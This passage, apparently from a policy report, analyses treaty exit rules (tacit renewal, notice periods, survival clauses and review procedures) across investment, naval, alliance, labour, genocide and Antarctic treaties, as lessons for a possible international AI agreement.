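1. During the initial term, neither government can end the treaty alone. This term lasts ten years in 72 per cent of the agreements and fifteen in another 15 per cent.
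2. When the initial term ends, the treaty continues unless one government has given notice. It either runs on with no new end date or renews for another fixed term.
3. A government that wants to leave sends a notice, usually six or twelve months ahead.
4. The treaty ends when the notice takes effect. Anyone who invests after that has no protection under it.
5. A survival clause continues to protect older investments, for ten years in about half of the agreements and fifteen in another quarter.

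On average, a government commits itself for more than 21 years when it brings a bilateral investment treaty into force. Eight treaties with Kuwait commit the parties for fifty years, including an initial term of thirty.

Governments seldom explain these clauses, even to the parliaments that ratify them, but Pohl thinks their purposes are fairly obvious. The initial term makes the negotiations worth the effort. The notice period gives the two governments time to renegotiate and gives investors time to finish their projects. The survival clause protects money that investors cannot quickly withdraw, for example from a mine, but it usually lasts just as long for shares that an investor could sell in a day. The only exception Pohl found is the treaty between Costa Rica and France, which protects mining investments for 20 years and all others for 15.

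### How common tacit renewal is

In Pohl's survey, 60 per cent of the agreements continue indefinitely after the initial term, and 32 per cent renew tacitly. Another 4.5 per cent have no initial term, so either government can leave at any time on notice. Just over 1 per cent renew once and then expire. The rest have unusual or unclear rules.

UNCTAD's *International Investment Policymaking in Transition*, also from 2013, gives a higher estimate of about 80 per cent for the share of bilateral investment treaties that a government can leave at any time after the initial term.

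Part of the difference comes from how the treaties are classified. UNCTAD's 80 per cent includes treaties with no initial term and treaties that nominally renew for fixed periods but allow exit during one, such as the treaty between Iceland and Mexico. Under that definition, Pohl's figure would rise from 60 to about 66 per cent at most.

The samples differ too. Pohl covered only agreements with at least one party among 55 economies, including the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland, which strongly prefer tacit renewal. UNCTAD sought to cover all treaties in force, examining those whose texts it had and estimating the rest from a representative sample of just over 300. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the remaining gap of 14 points.

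A later and larger count is closer to Pohl's. *Terminating a Bilateral Investment Treaty* (Bernasconi-Osterwalder, Brewin and colleagues, 2020) reports figures from an UNCTAD project that classified 2,536 treaties by their clauses. The project found open-ended continuation in 1,621 treaties (64 per cent) and tacit renewal in 616 (24 per cent). Even if all the others allowed exit at any time, the share that did so would be only 76 per cent, so the earlier estimate of 80 per cent was probably a little high. Tacit renewal seems to govern between a quarter and a third of investment treaties.

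### The cost of a missed deadline

Suppose a treaty has a ten-year initial term, ten-year renewals, twelve months' notice and a 15-year survival clause. A government that wants to leave at the end of year 10 must give notice by the end of year 9. If it misses this deadline, the treaty binds it to the end of year 20 and protects investments made by then, including those made during the second term, to the end of year 35.

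If a treaty instead continues indefinitely with the same notice period, a government that gives notice a month late leaves a month late. The table assumes that this treaty also allows exit exactly at the end of the initial term. Only about 29 per cent of the open-ended treaties Pohl surveyed expressly allow this.

| When notice arrives | Tacit renewal: treaty ends | Tacit renewal: survival ends | Open-ended: treaty ends | Open-ended: survival ends |
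|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 9 | Year 10 | Year 25 | Year 10 | Year 25 |
| One month later | Year 20 | Year 35 | Year 10 and one month | Year 25 and one month |
| End of year 12 | Year 20 | Year 35 | Year 13 | Year 28 |
| End of year 19 | Year 20 | Year 35 | Year 20 | Year 35 |
| One month later | Year 30 | Year 45 | Year 20 and one month | Year 35 and one month |

A government may also decide to leave in the middle of a term. If it does so at a random moment during a ten-year renewal, it waits between one and eleven years, or six on average. Under open-ended continuation it always waits one year. The difference nearly disappears with shorter renewals. South Africa's treaty with Spain renewed every two years, so the average wait would have been one year plus the notice period.

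Even a government that knows the deadline can miss it, because under the Vienna Convention a notice normally counts from the day the other state receives it, not the day it is sent. Some treaties are also unclear, such as the one between Morocco and the Belgium–Luxembourg union, which mentions notice periods of both six and twelve months. Pohl found 48 agreements, 2.3 per cent of his sample, whose wording did not settle when they would expire or how a party could end them.

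Another danger, according to Bernasconi-Osterwalder and colleagues, is that a government may still be renegotiating an old treaty when its chance to leave passes. This gives the other government a reason to prolong the talks, since a threat to leave may give little leverage for most of a decade after the deadline. UNCTAD notes that some governments give notice to get the other side to resume negotiations.

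Tacit renewal gives investors less certainty than one might expect. Pohl compares two treaties that entered into force in late 1999. The treaty between Lithuania and the Belgium–Luxembourg union renews every ten years unless a party gives six months' notice. In March 2009 an investor could count on it for only six more months, but a few weeks later for ten and a half years. Either party can leave the treaty between France and Moldova on twelve months' notice, so an investor could always count on at least a year.

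Pohl finds it hard to say why anyone would want such large swings. Negotiators may have copied Swiss and Dutch treaties from the 1960s. Those treaties renewed for one year at a time, so missing a deadline mattered little.

### Governments that left

By 2013 Pohl knew of only eight agreements in his survey that one government had ended alone. South Africa had ended three of them. In September 2012 it notified the Belgium–Luxembourg union that it would not renew their treaty, which was due to expire the following March. According to UNCTAD, South Africa also intended to end its treaties with other European countries, because most were approaching a deadline after which they would renew for ten years or more. The South African government told an OECD meeting that it had acted when it did because renewal was approaching.

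Pohl suggests that fixed renewals may speed up exits, probably the opposite of what the negotiators wanted. Four of the eight treaties would otherwise have renewed for another ten years. Eight cases are too few to show this, especially when three come from one government. South Africa also gave notice in 2013 under its treaty with Switzerland, which it could have left at any time, so a general change of policy seems to explain its exits better than the renewal rule.

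The reasoning is still plausible. A government that has doubts about an open-ended treaty loses little by waiting another year to decide. Under tacit renewal, the same delay may bind it for another ten years, so it has some reason to give notice now and negotiate afterwards.

Three other governments ended treaties on a larger scale, as Bernasconi-Osterwalder and colleagues describe:

- Ecuador ended nine treaties in 2008, after adopting a constitution that barred it from ceding jurisdiction to international arbitration. It ended another in 2011 and 16 more in 2017.
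- Indonesia ended its treaties with 25 states between 2014 and 2017.
- India sent notices to 61 partners in 2016, after approving a new model treaty. The initial terms of these treaties had ended or were about to end.

India could probably give notice of termination to so many partners at once because its treaties seldom required it to wait for a particular year. Pohl notes that several Indian and Indonesian treaties nominally renew for fixed periods but allow termination at any time after the initial term.

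Tacit renewal did not permanently stop any of these governments from leaving. It delays exit for a government that keeps track of its deadlines, but the government knows when it can leave. If it changes its mind in year 12, for example, it can leave in year 20. It may not have to keep track of the deadline until then, because Pohl points out that a government could send its notice well in advance. Tacit renewal keeps a government bound for term after term only if the government overlooks the deadlines or cannot decide in time.

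In 2017, for the first time, governments terminated more investment treaties (22) than they signed (18). Bernasconi-Osterwalder and colleagues put total terminations at 309 by the end of 2019. UNCTAD's total was at least 600 by the end of 2025, though it includes broader economic agreements with investment provisions. Much of the increase probably came from European Union members, which were preparing in early 2020 to end their remaining investment treaties with each other through a joint agreement.

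Terminations have since slowed. UNCTAD (2025) counted only four in 2024, and there were nine in 2025. Of those nine agreements, three were replaced by new ones, three were terminated unilaterally, two were terminated by mutual consent, and one expired. At least 2,661 agreements were still in force at the end of 2025.

### Inertia, satisfaction or weakness

Most governments have kept treaties that they could leave. UNCTAD estimated that by the end of 2013 either party could end more than 1,300 bilateral investment treaties at any time. A later UNCTAD study, which Bernasconi-Osterwalder and colleagues cite, found that governments had ended only 212 by March 2017. A new treaty replaced the old one in 63 per cent of these cases, and one government left without a replacement in only 28 per cent, or about 59.

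These figures could mean that most governments are satisfied. The replacements suggest that many governments dislike their old terms but still want a treaty. However, rollover also keeps a treaty in force when nobody in the government has thought about it for twenty years.

The effect of investors' claims suggests that tacit renewal reflects inertia. *When do states renegotiate investment agreements?* (Haftel and Thompson, 2018) links renegotiation to arbitration. A government that has to defend itself against a claim learns what its treaty can cost. UNCTAD likewise observes that governments signed many of these treaties in the 1990s, before the number of disputes rose and made them more cautious. If a claim changes a government's view of an unchanged treaty, the government's earlier silence was weak evidence of approval.

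A government may also stay in a treaty it dislikes because it is too weak to leave. The political scientist Huikuri finds that weaker states' ability to end or renegotiate their treaties depends partly on whether their bargaining power relative to the treaty partner has changed. A poor country that relies on a rich partner for aid or investment may expect to lose more by leaving than by staying. In the five-state example, such a country has a high exit cost, *w*, so its continued membership is stronger evidence of the partner's power than of its own support for the treaty.

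The survival clause gives even a dissatisfied government less reason to end the treaty. With a year's notice and 15 years of survival, claims over existing investments can continue for 16 years. At a 5 per cent discount rate, as in the USMCA example, a yearly saving that starts after 16 years is worth only 46 per cent as much as one that starts immediately. New investments lose protection once the treaty ends, so the government gains something sooner, but most of the benefit may go to its successors.

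None of this evidence shows how many treaties survive for each reason. Treaties that expire unless renewed should eventually provide a better test. Under India's model treaty of 2015, an agreement lapses after ten years unless both governments agree in writing to renew it, and Morocco and Nigeria signed a treaty with a similar rule in 2016. If governments renew such treaties, they presumably want them. If many lapse, that will suggest that rollover has kept older treaties in force without much support, although some may lapse because officials are busy.

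### Why survival clauses have force

Survival clauses prolong these commitments more than renewal rules do. Pohl worked out what would happen if, in 2013, every government gave notice under every treaty at the next opportunity. Nearly 60 per cent of the treaties could end within a year, but almost all would still protect some investments in 2024, more than half in 2029, and more than a quarter in 2033. Two would have effects until 2053.

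Free trade agreements differ from bilateral investment treaties. Of the 52 broader economic agreements in Pohl's survey, only one had an initial term, and most had no survival clause. This is probably because a country can respond to a partner's exit with tariffs, but an investor who has built a power station cannot. Once the station is built, the host government may gain by cutting the prices it pays or seizing the station, and a right to end the treaty at short notice would make this easier.

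The survival clause is effective because investors can enforce it themselves. An investor can bring a case under a treaty that ended years earlier, as long as the survival period is still running. It does not need the support of its own government, which might prefer to avoid a dispute. If the investor wins, it can ask courts in many other countries to seize the losing state's commercial property. Investors had brought 1,463 known cases by the end of 2025, most of them under older agreements, so a government leaving a treaty has good reason to take the risk of a claim seriously.

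In 39 of the agreements Pohl studied, the survival clause covers only investments made before the notice of termination. A company that may not know a government has sent notice could therefore invest during the notice period and lose all its treaty protection within a year, while a competitor that invested a month earlier, before the notice, would keep its protection for ten years.

A government also gains less by leaving a single treaty if it remains party to others. Pohl expects that investors might route their money through a country whose treaty has longer to run. A replacement treaty may also contain a most-favoured-nation clause, which promises to treat the partner's investors no worse than those from any other country. UNCTAD warns that unless the drafters limit this clause, investors may be able to use it to claim the stronger rights in an old treaty with a third country.

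A government cannot remove a survival clause on its own, but may be able to with its partner's consent. In 2009 and 2010 the Czech Republic ended four treaties with other EU members and agreed with them that the survival clauses would no longer apply. Australia and Hong Kong cancelled a 15-year survival clause when they replaced their treaty in 2019. The trade agreement between Canada and the European Union allows claims under eight older treaties for only three years after those treaties end.

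Some lawyers argue that investors have rights of their own under these treaties, which governments cannot take away. Others reply that a treaty depends on the continuing consent of the states that made it. Bernasconi-Osterwalder and colleagues accept the second view, and recent practice supports it. If it is correct, a survival clause binds a government that ends the treaty on its own, but not two governments that end it together. The other government can then ask for something in return for releasing the one that wants to leave from the clause, often a new treaty.

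Arms control treaties have no similar group of private claimants. Suppose a survival clause required a state to admit weapons inspectors for ten years after withdrawing. If the state refused, no company could sue for damages, and the remaining parties would have to decide whether to confront it. The same would be true of most duties that outlast a state's exit from an AI agreement.

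## Minimum terms and exit windows in security, labour and human rights treaties

Security treaties have no private investors to enforce them, so their negotiators have relied more on restricting when parties can leave. Many give the parties no ordinary right to withdraw for the first ten or twenty years, and require notice after that.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Five naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to stop a race to build capital ships, mainly battleships. It capped the United States and the British Empire at 525,000 tons each, Japan at 315,000, and France and Italy at 175,000 each.

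Article XXIII of the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) kept the treaty in force until 31 December 1936. The treaty would end on that date if any power had given notice at least two years earlier, and otherwise would continue until two years after a power gave notice. The power giving notice did not have to give a reason.

The treaty took effect in August 1923, so the minimum term was a little over 13 years. A power that went to war during that time could suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended. Any power could also call a conference if it thought new circumstances had affected its security, but amendments required unanimous agreement.

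On 29 December 1934, two days before the first deadline, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty. If it had missed the deadline, the treaty would have ended a little later. Japan objected to the ratio that held its battleship fleet to 60 per cent of the American one. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan had wanted all the powers to give notice together, but none would. Joint notice would have made the end of the treaty look like a common decision. The US State Department accepted in a telegram at the time that Japan had "a legal right" to act as it did.

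US Secretary of State Hull (1934) pointed out in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that the limits still applied for two more years, which left time to negotiate. Article XXIII also required the five powers to meet within a year of the notice, although they had already agreed in 1930 to hold a conference in 1935. They met from 9 December 1935 to 26 March 1936, according to the US State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935*.

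Japan asked for a fleet as large as the American and British ones, and left the talks on 15 January when they refused. *London Naval Treaties* records that the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty on 25 March. The notice period therefore gave those three time to replace the old treaty before it ended, but it did not bring Japan back. In the US Naval Institute's account, American and British leaders were confident of winning an arms race against Japan and no longer thought the treaty essential, so they had little reason to offer concessions.

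Japan's two-year notice period delayed construction more than preparation. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty ended, having ordered at least one of them the previous July. Japan began planning the battleship Yamato after announcing its decision to leave. It laid the ship's keel in November 1937 and brought it into service in December 1941, seven years after the notice. At about 64,000 tons, Yamato was far above the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons per ship. The other powers had much more than two years to respond, mainly because battleships took so long to build.

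### Why one notice released all five powers

The Washington Naval Treaty's limits made sense only in relation to one another. If Japan had left alone, the United States and Britain would have had to stay at 525,000 tons while Japan built without limit. Ending the treaty for everyone prevented this and gave Japan more to lose by leaving. Japan had accepted its lower ceiling in return for an American and British promise not to add fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, and its notice released them from that promise too.

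Japan still left. In 1930 Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi argued that Japan could not win an arms race and persuaded the government to accept another naval treaty. By 1934 the admirals who opposed the treaties had driven his supporters out of influential posts. In the bargaining model, each state has a single cost of leaving, *w*, but Japan's depended a good deal on who was in power.

In 1934 the two strongest navies wanted to keep the Washington limits, but a weaker one gave notice to end them. The case shows that a notice period can hold a dissatisfied weaker state to its limits for two years, but not whether it would hold a state with a large lead.

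### Alliances with a long first term

The Four-Power Treaty, from the same conference in Washington, had a shorter term. The United States, Britain, France and Japan promised to respect one another's Pacific islands for ten years, after which any of them could end the treaty on twelve months' notice. Later alliances also often combined a long first term with a year's notice.

Western European governments wanted very long terms after the Second World War. Michaels (2024) recounts in *An Indefinite Alliance* that Britain and France signed a fifty-year alliance at Dunkirk in 1947, and that the Brussels Treaty, with Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, took over its duration clause. The British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had chosen fifty years because he had recently offered the Soviet Union the same term. The United States wanted a shorter term for the North Atlantic Treaty because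 its officials thought the Senate would otherwise reject it. European negotiators saw a long term as a deterrent, and Luxembourg's delegate hoped it would also strengthen any Soviet leaders who opposed war.

Article 13 of the *North Atlantic Treaty* (1949) allows any party to leave "one year after its notice of denunciation" once the treaty has been in force for twenty years. The wording does not settle whether a government could have given notice in the nineteenth year and left in August 1969, or had to wait until then to give notice. If a party leaves, the treaty continues for the other members.

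Article X of the 1960 security treaty between the United States and Japan, in a copy from the CIA, allows either government to give notice of termination after the treaty has been in force for ten years. The treaty then ends one year after notice. It entered into force on 23 June 1960, according to United Nations records, so notice could not have ended it before June 1971.

The Japanese government benefited from this default. Parliament's approval of the treaty in 1960 had set off enormous protests, and the prime minister, Nobusuke Kishi, resigned soon afterwards. There were large protests again when the first term ended in 1970, but the government needed no new vote to continue the treaty, which stayed in force because it gave no notice of termination.

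Since 1969, a party to the North Atlantic Treaty has only had to give one year's notice to leave. France left the alliance's integrated military command in 1966 but remained a party to the treaty, and Michaels notes that no member had withdrawn as of 2024. Governments stay in an alliance as long as they value their allies' promise to defend them, which they lose by leaving, so the exit clause should not be credited for this record. Pakistan left the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, another Western alliance, in 1973, and Iran and Pakistan left the Central Treaty Organization in 1979.

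A notice period can also give a government time to change its mind. The Rio Treaty of 1947, an alliance of American states, has no end date and requires two years' notice to withdraw. Peru gave notice in 1990 and cancelled it in 1991. Uruguay gave notice in 2019 and cancelled it in 2020, after an election brought in a new government. With three months' notice, as in New START, Uruguay would probably have left before the new government took office.

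### Alliances that renewed for fixed periods

Communist governments more often chose tacit renewal. The Sino-Soviet alliance of February 1950 was to last thirty years and then renew for five years at a time, unless one side gave notice a year before the current period ended. China announced on 3 April 1979 that it would not renew. The treaty had taken effect on 11 April 1950, so the announcement came eight days before the deadline. If China had missed the deadline, the alliance would have lasted until April 1985.

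By then the two countries had been rivals for almost twenty years, and their troops had fought on the border in 1969. The treaty contained no right to leave before its thirtieth year, so it remained legally in force even though each government saw the other as a likely enemy and neither could have counted on the other's help.

The Warsaw Pact of 1955, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe, had a first term of twenty years. It then continued for another ten years for every member that had not given notice a year before the term ended, so the first lawful exit date was in 1975. Two members moved to leave before then, and the exit clause had little to do with either outcome. Albania stopped taking part in 1961 and formally left in 1968, about seven years early. Hungary announced that it was leaving in 1956, but Soviet troops invaded and installed a new leadership, which kept the country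 in the pact.

### Rollover between the United States and the Soviet Union

On 25 May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which has rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing or colliding with one another. It renews automatically every three years, whereas the SALT I Interim Agreement on strategic arms, which they signed the next day, would lapse by default.

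The agreement's three-year periods have little practical effect, because either side may end it at any time on six months' notice. Some investment treaties also have nominal renewals and allow exit at any time.

Renewal periods matter in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974 to ban underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. It entered into force only on 11 December 1990. Under Article V, it lasts five years and renews for successive five-year periods unless one side gives notice at least six months before a period ends. A companion treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes renews in a similar way, and neither side may end it while the test ban remains in force.

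Article V also lets a party withdraw because of extraordinary events, as New START does, but with six months' notice. The five-year periods therefore bind only a government that is unwilling to claim that such events have occurred.

Neither government announced by the most recent renewal deadline, 11 June 2025, that it was ending the test ban treaty, so the current period should run until December 2030. New START expired on 5 February 2026, eight weeks after the test ban treaty rolled over. The same two governments were in office on both dates, and relations between them were no better in December than in February. Neither the rollover nor the expiry required a decision by either government.

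However, the United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and Russia had not done so since the Soviet Union's last test in 1990, so the treaty did not require either country to stop anything it was doing. When Donald Trump announced in October 2025 that American testing would resume, the June deadline had already passed, but he could still have ordered tests below 150 kilotons without breaching this treaty. The Incidents at Sea Agreement requires even less sacrifice, since both navies want to avoid collisions. These agreements show that rival powers will accept automatic rollover in a security treaty, but they are weak evidence that a leading state would accept it for limits that hold back its most valuable technology.

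### One year in every ten

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, has a much stricter window. Under the standard clause in most of its conventions, a state can first give notice to leave ten years after the convention first took effect, and has one year to do so. If it does not, it is bound for another ten years, and the window reopens at the end of each ten-year period. Notice takes effect after one year.

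The ten years run from the convention's starting date regardless of when a state joined, so all parties share the same window. A state that joins on the first day must wait eleven years to leave, while one that joins just before a window opens can leave in little more than a year. A state that misses a window by a day must wait ten years, nine for the next window to open and one for the notice period.

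The 1948 convention on night work by women, which barred employers in industry from having most women work at night, shows how much this timing can matter. It took effect on 27 February 1951, so its fourth exit window ran from February 1991 to February 1992. On 25 July 1991, during that window, the European Court of Justice ruled in a French case, Stoeckel, that a member of the European Community could not generally ban night work for women if it allowed the same work for men. Governments bound by both the convention and Community law now had conflicting obligations.

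France, Belgium, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain all gave notice before the window closed, and the convention stopped binding them in early 1993. If the court had ruled a year later, they would have missed the window and could not have given notice until February 2001, so the convention would have bound them until February 2002.

Missing a window would not necessarily have put the governments in breach of European law before the next one. In 1993 the same court held that national judges could still apply such a ban where required by an agreement with non-member countries that predated the Community's founding treaty. But for most of a decade, the governments would have had to either keep a rule that the court considered discriminatory or break their promise to the ILO.

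A shared exit window makes it easy for several governments to leave at once. This does limited harm to a labour convention, because France's withdrawal does not make working conditions in Norway unsafe. In an arms treaty, each government would watch what the others did during the window, and one withdrawal notice could lead to more. The American and Soviet drafters of the NPT rejected Italy's proposal partly because they did not want a recurring exit date.

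ILO conventions do not let states withdraw early in an emergency. Under the night work convention, as under many others, a state that ratified a newer convention revising it automatically left the old one once the newer one was in force. This lets the organisation update its standards without waiting for a withdrawal window, but a government cannot use it just to escape an obligation.

### The Genocide Convention

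The Genocide Convention of 1948 uses shorter periods. It took effect on 12 January 1951 for an initial ten years. Under Article XIV, it then renews every five years for each party that has not given notice of withdrawal at least six months before the period ends. The current period ends in January 2031, so a state that wanted to leave then would have to give notice by July 2030. The convention would continue for the other parties unless withdrawals left fewer than sixteen.

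The Genocide Convention gives states a regular chance to leave, but leaving would change little because customary international law prohibits genocide whether or not a state belongs to the convention. A state that left would mainly escape the clause allowing other parties to sue it before the International Court of Justice, and many states had already excluded that clause when they joined. No state denounced the convention in its first seventy years, but this is little evidence of the renewal rule's effect, since any government that gave notice would have had to explain publicly why it no longer wanted to be bound.

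### Termination only if both sides agree

Under the strictest rule, neither party can leave on its own. China and North Korea signed a treaty of alliance on 11 July 1961, in which each promised immediate military help if the other was attacked. Under Article VII, the treaty stays in force until the two governments agree to amend or end it. It has no fixed term, although news reports often describe it as renewing every twenty years.

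Five days earlier, North Korea had signed a similar alliance with the Soviet Union. That treaty had a ten-year term and then renewed for five years at a time unless one side gave a year's notice. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia no longer wanted the obligation and told North Korea in 1995 that it would not renew. The treaty ended in September 1996. China also established relations with South Korea in the early 1990s, but it could not have ended its own alliance with North Korea by giving notice, and that alliance remains in force.

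North Korea can keep its alliance with China in force by refusing to agree to end it. New START had the opposite rule, which let the American government end the treaty by refusing to extend it.

In the five-state example, the leading state loses 2 if the treaty continues, and the other four gain a combined 9. If the treaty could end only by agreement, the leading state would have to buy its release. It would offer at most 2 and the others would want at least 9, so the treaty would continue without any payment. A state that foresaw this might refuse to join, particularly if it expected to become the leading state later. China accepted such a commitment in 1961 to a much weaker neighbour whose survival it considered important to its own security.

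Even under this rule, China would have to decide for itself whether an attack had triggered its promise. The Chinese newspaper Global Times argued in 2017 that China should stay neutral if North Korea struck the United States first.

### The longest wait and the notice required

The table shows the longest a state might have to wait to leave each treaty lawfully if it decided to do so at the worst moment. For most of these treaties, this maximum wait changes after the first term ends.

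| Treaty | Longest wait, from the treaty's first day | Longest wait after the first term | Notice | Emergency exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 13 years and 4 months | 2 years | 2 years | Suspension in wartime |
| North Atlantic Treaty | 20 or 21 years | 1 year | 1 year | No |
| US–Japan treaty (1960) | 11 years | 1 year | 1 year | No |
| Sino-Soviet alliance | 30 years | 6 years | 1 year | No |
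| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 5 years | 5½ years | 6 months | Yes, on 6 months' notice |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | No |
| ILO conventions (standard clause) | 11 years | 10 years | 1 year | No |
| Genocide Convention | 10 years | 5½ years | 6 months | No |
| China–North Korea alliance | No limit | No limit | None; both must agree | No |

A state that must wait years to leave a treaty may still give the other parties little warning. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, a government could decide to leave five years before the end of a period, prepare quietly, and tell the other side only six months before it ended. The Washington treaty always gave the other parties at least two years' warning. Fixed renewal periods help negotiators who mainly want to keep a state bound, but the length of notice matters more if they want time to respond when it leaves.

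An emergency exit clause can cancel most of the effect of a long wait before withdrawal. A state that claims extraordinary events can leave the test ban treaty in six months instead of five and a half years. Alliances, labour conventions and the Genocide Convention have no such clause. Finke considers the Washington treaty a relative success and cites it as a reason to omit a withdrawal clause from an AI agreement if no state outside the agreement could develop frontier AI.

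Because he expects such a state may exist, he recommends an emergency exit on four months' notice, which is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements. He bases the figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took around four months. If an outsider started building one, a member that had to wait two years to leave would still be bound long after it was running. The powers at Washington had less reason to worry about this, because they were all the great powers that remained after the First World War.

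## The Antarctic Treaty's right to call a review

Most of the alliances and arms treaties in the last section let a government leave by giving notice after a first term. The Antarctic Treaty has no end date and no such right. A voting member can leave under the treaty's own terms only after an attempt to amend the treaty has failed.

Twelve governments signed the treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it took effect on 23 June 1961. It reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions there. It also opens every station to inspection at any time. Its voting members, called the Consultative Parties, are the twelve original signatories and any later member that does substantial research on the continent.

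The parties to the Antarctic Treaty banned mining in a separate agreement, the Protocol on Environmental Protection, which they adopted in Madrid in 1991. The first year in which a state can ask for a conference to review the Protocol is 2048. Many people mistakenly believe that the treaty or the mining ban expires that year. In 2016 the 29 Consultative Parties passed a resolution supporting the ban, partly to answer press reports that it would "expire", according to Maritime Professional's *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctic* (2016).

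The Antarctic Treaty has no minimum duration, although the summary in NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* gives it one of 30 years. Under Article XII, 30 years is how long a Consultative Party had to wait before it could call a review conference.

The waiting period for calling a review ended in June 1991. In a 1984 debate at the United Nations, the delegate of Antigua and Barbuda worried that every country capable of joining a scramble for Antarctica belonged to the treaty and could call a review in 1991. None did that year. Around the treaty's sixtieth anniversary, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the parties could still call a review and had never formally amended the treaty.

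### Two ways to change the treaty

Article XII of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961) has two procedures for changing the treaty. Under the ordinary one, every Consultative Party must agree to an amendment and then ratify it, so one refusal at either stage blocks the change. Once an amendment is in force, non-voting members have two years to ratify it, or they are treated as having withdrawn.

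The second procedure, the review conference, has been available since 1991:

1. One Consultative Party sends a request to the US government, which is the treaty's depositary. No other party has to support the request, and the conference must take place as soon as practicable.
2. All the parties may attend. They can approve an amendment by a majority of those present, if this includes a majority of the Consultative Parties.
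3. The United States sends the amendment to all the parties. It takes effect only when every Consultative Party has ratified it, as under the ordinary procedure.
4. If the amendment is not in force two years later, any party may give notice of withdrawal. It leaves two years after the United States receives the notice.

A majority can therefore approve a change but cannot bring it into force. *America on the Ice*, Klotz's 1990 study of American policy, omits the need for ratification when it states that an amendment under this procedure needs only majority approval. If all 29 Consultative Parties attended, 15 votes could provide the required majority of Consultative Parties, but any one of the other 14 could still stop the amendment by not ratifying it.

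Klotz suggests that a government determined to leave could propose an amendment the others were sure to approve, then refuse to ratify it. This would not work for a Consultative Party under the ordinary procedure, because its refusal would only block the amendment. It could work after a review conference, when a stalled amendment gives every party a right to leave, including the party that stalled it.

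The treaty provides no other way to withdraw. It has no emergency withdrawal clause like the one in New START, although it was partly an arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. To leave, a state that could not use Article XII would need the consent of all the parties or one of the narrow grounds in general treaty law, such as a fundamental change of circumstances.

### The mining ban after 2048

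Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The Protocol took effect on 14 January 1998. Until January 2048, the parties can change the ban only through the treaty's ordinary procedure, which requires every Consultative Party to agree.

After that, any Consultative Party can call a review conference, under rules that Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty* reproduces in full. Adopting a change requires a majority of the Protocol's parties, including three-quarters of the states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. Dodds (2021), in *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty 30th anniversary*, puts the number of these states at 26, so at least 20 must vote in favour and seven can block adoption.

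The change then takes effect once three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties have ratified it, including all 26 of the original group. Each of the 26 therefore has a veto, which makes this a rule requiring the consent of named states. The three-quarters threshold currently adds no further requirement, because the 26 make up almost 90 per cent of the 29 Consultative Parties. It would matter only if there were at least 35.

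The mining ban also cannot be lifted unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force, with an agreed way of deciding whether any mining is acceptable and on what terms. A conference therefore cannot delete Article 7 without also adopting mining rules, and those rules must protect the interests of every state with a position on Antarctic territory. The Conversation's *In 30 years the Antarctic Treaty becomes modifiable* omits this condition when it suggests that the parties could reject the ban in 2048 and start mining.

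In 1988, governments completed an agreement that would have allowed mining in Antarctica under strict controls. Australia, joined by France, then decided not to bring it into force and pressed for a ban instead, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*.

If a conference after 2048 adopts a change to the mining ban and the change is not in force three years later, any party may give notice to leave the Protocol. The wording seems to limit this right to changes to the ban, so a stalled amendment on environmental assessments, for example, would not let a party leave. According to Daily Maverick (2025), the United States insisted on the withdrawal clause to protect possible future rights to exploit Antarctic resources.

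Three years may be too short to ratify even a change that every government supports. The Protocol could not take effect until all 26 states had ratified it, which took more than six years from its adoption in October 1991. If the same states took as long to ratify a mining amendment, the right to leave would arise before they had finished.

### The earliest dates for leaving

No state could leave the Protocol before January 2053 under its withdrawal clause, which Daily Maverick dates from January 2048. Even that assumes a state requested a review on the first possible day and a conference immediately met and adopted a change to the mining ban. The change would have until January 2051 to take effect. If it had not taken effect by then, a state could give notice and leave two years later. Organising a conference and negotiating mining rules would take time, so the real date would be later.

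The treaty's own procedure is at least a year shorter. Under the same unrealistic assumption that the conference happens instantly, a state that requested a review in June 1991 could have left in June 1995.

| Step | Antarctic Treaty | Environmental Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| First date for requesting a review | June 1991 | January 2048 |
| Votes needed to adopt a change | Majority of parties present, including a majority of Consultative Parties | Majority of parties, including 20 of the 26 Consultative Parties of 1991 |
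| Ratifications needed | Every Consultative Party | Three-quarters of Consultative Parties, including all 26 |
| Wait before a party can give notice | Two years | Three years |
| Notice period | Two years | Two years |
| Earliest exit with an instant conference | June 1995 | January 2053 |
| Earliest exit if the conference takes a year | June 1996 | January 2054 |

A state that requested a review of the treaty in January 2027 could leave in January 2032 if the conference took a year. Leaving might not free it from the mining ban. Only members of the treaty can join the Protocol, but the Protocol has its own withdrawal clause and no rule for a member that later leaves the treaty. The other parties could argue that the ban still applied.

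### Vetoes and exits

The Antarctic Treaty's default outcome is continued restraint. Unlike a party to New START, a state cannot free itself by letting talks fail.

A dissatisfied state can call a conference alone, but to gain the right to withdraw it must first persuade a majority there to approve an amendment. If the majority rejects every proposal, the state has no right to leave, however long it waits. Because withdrawal also depends on the approved amendment then failing, the other members collectively control whether that right ever arises.

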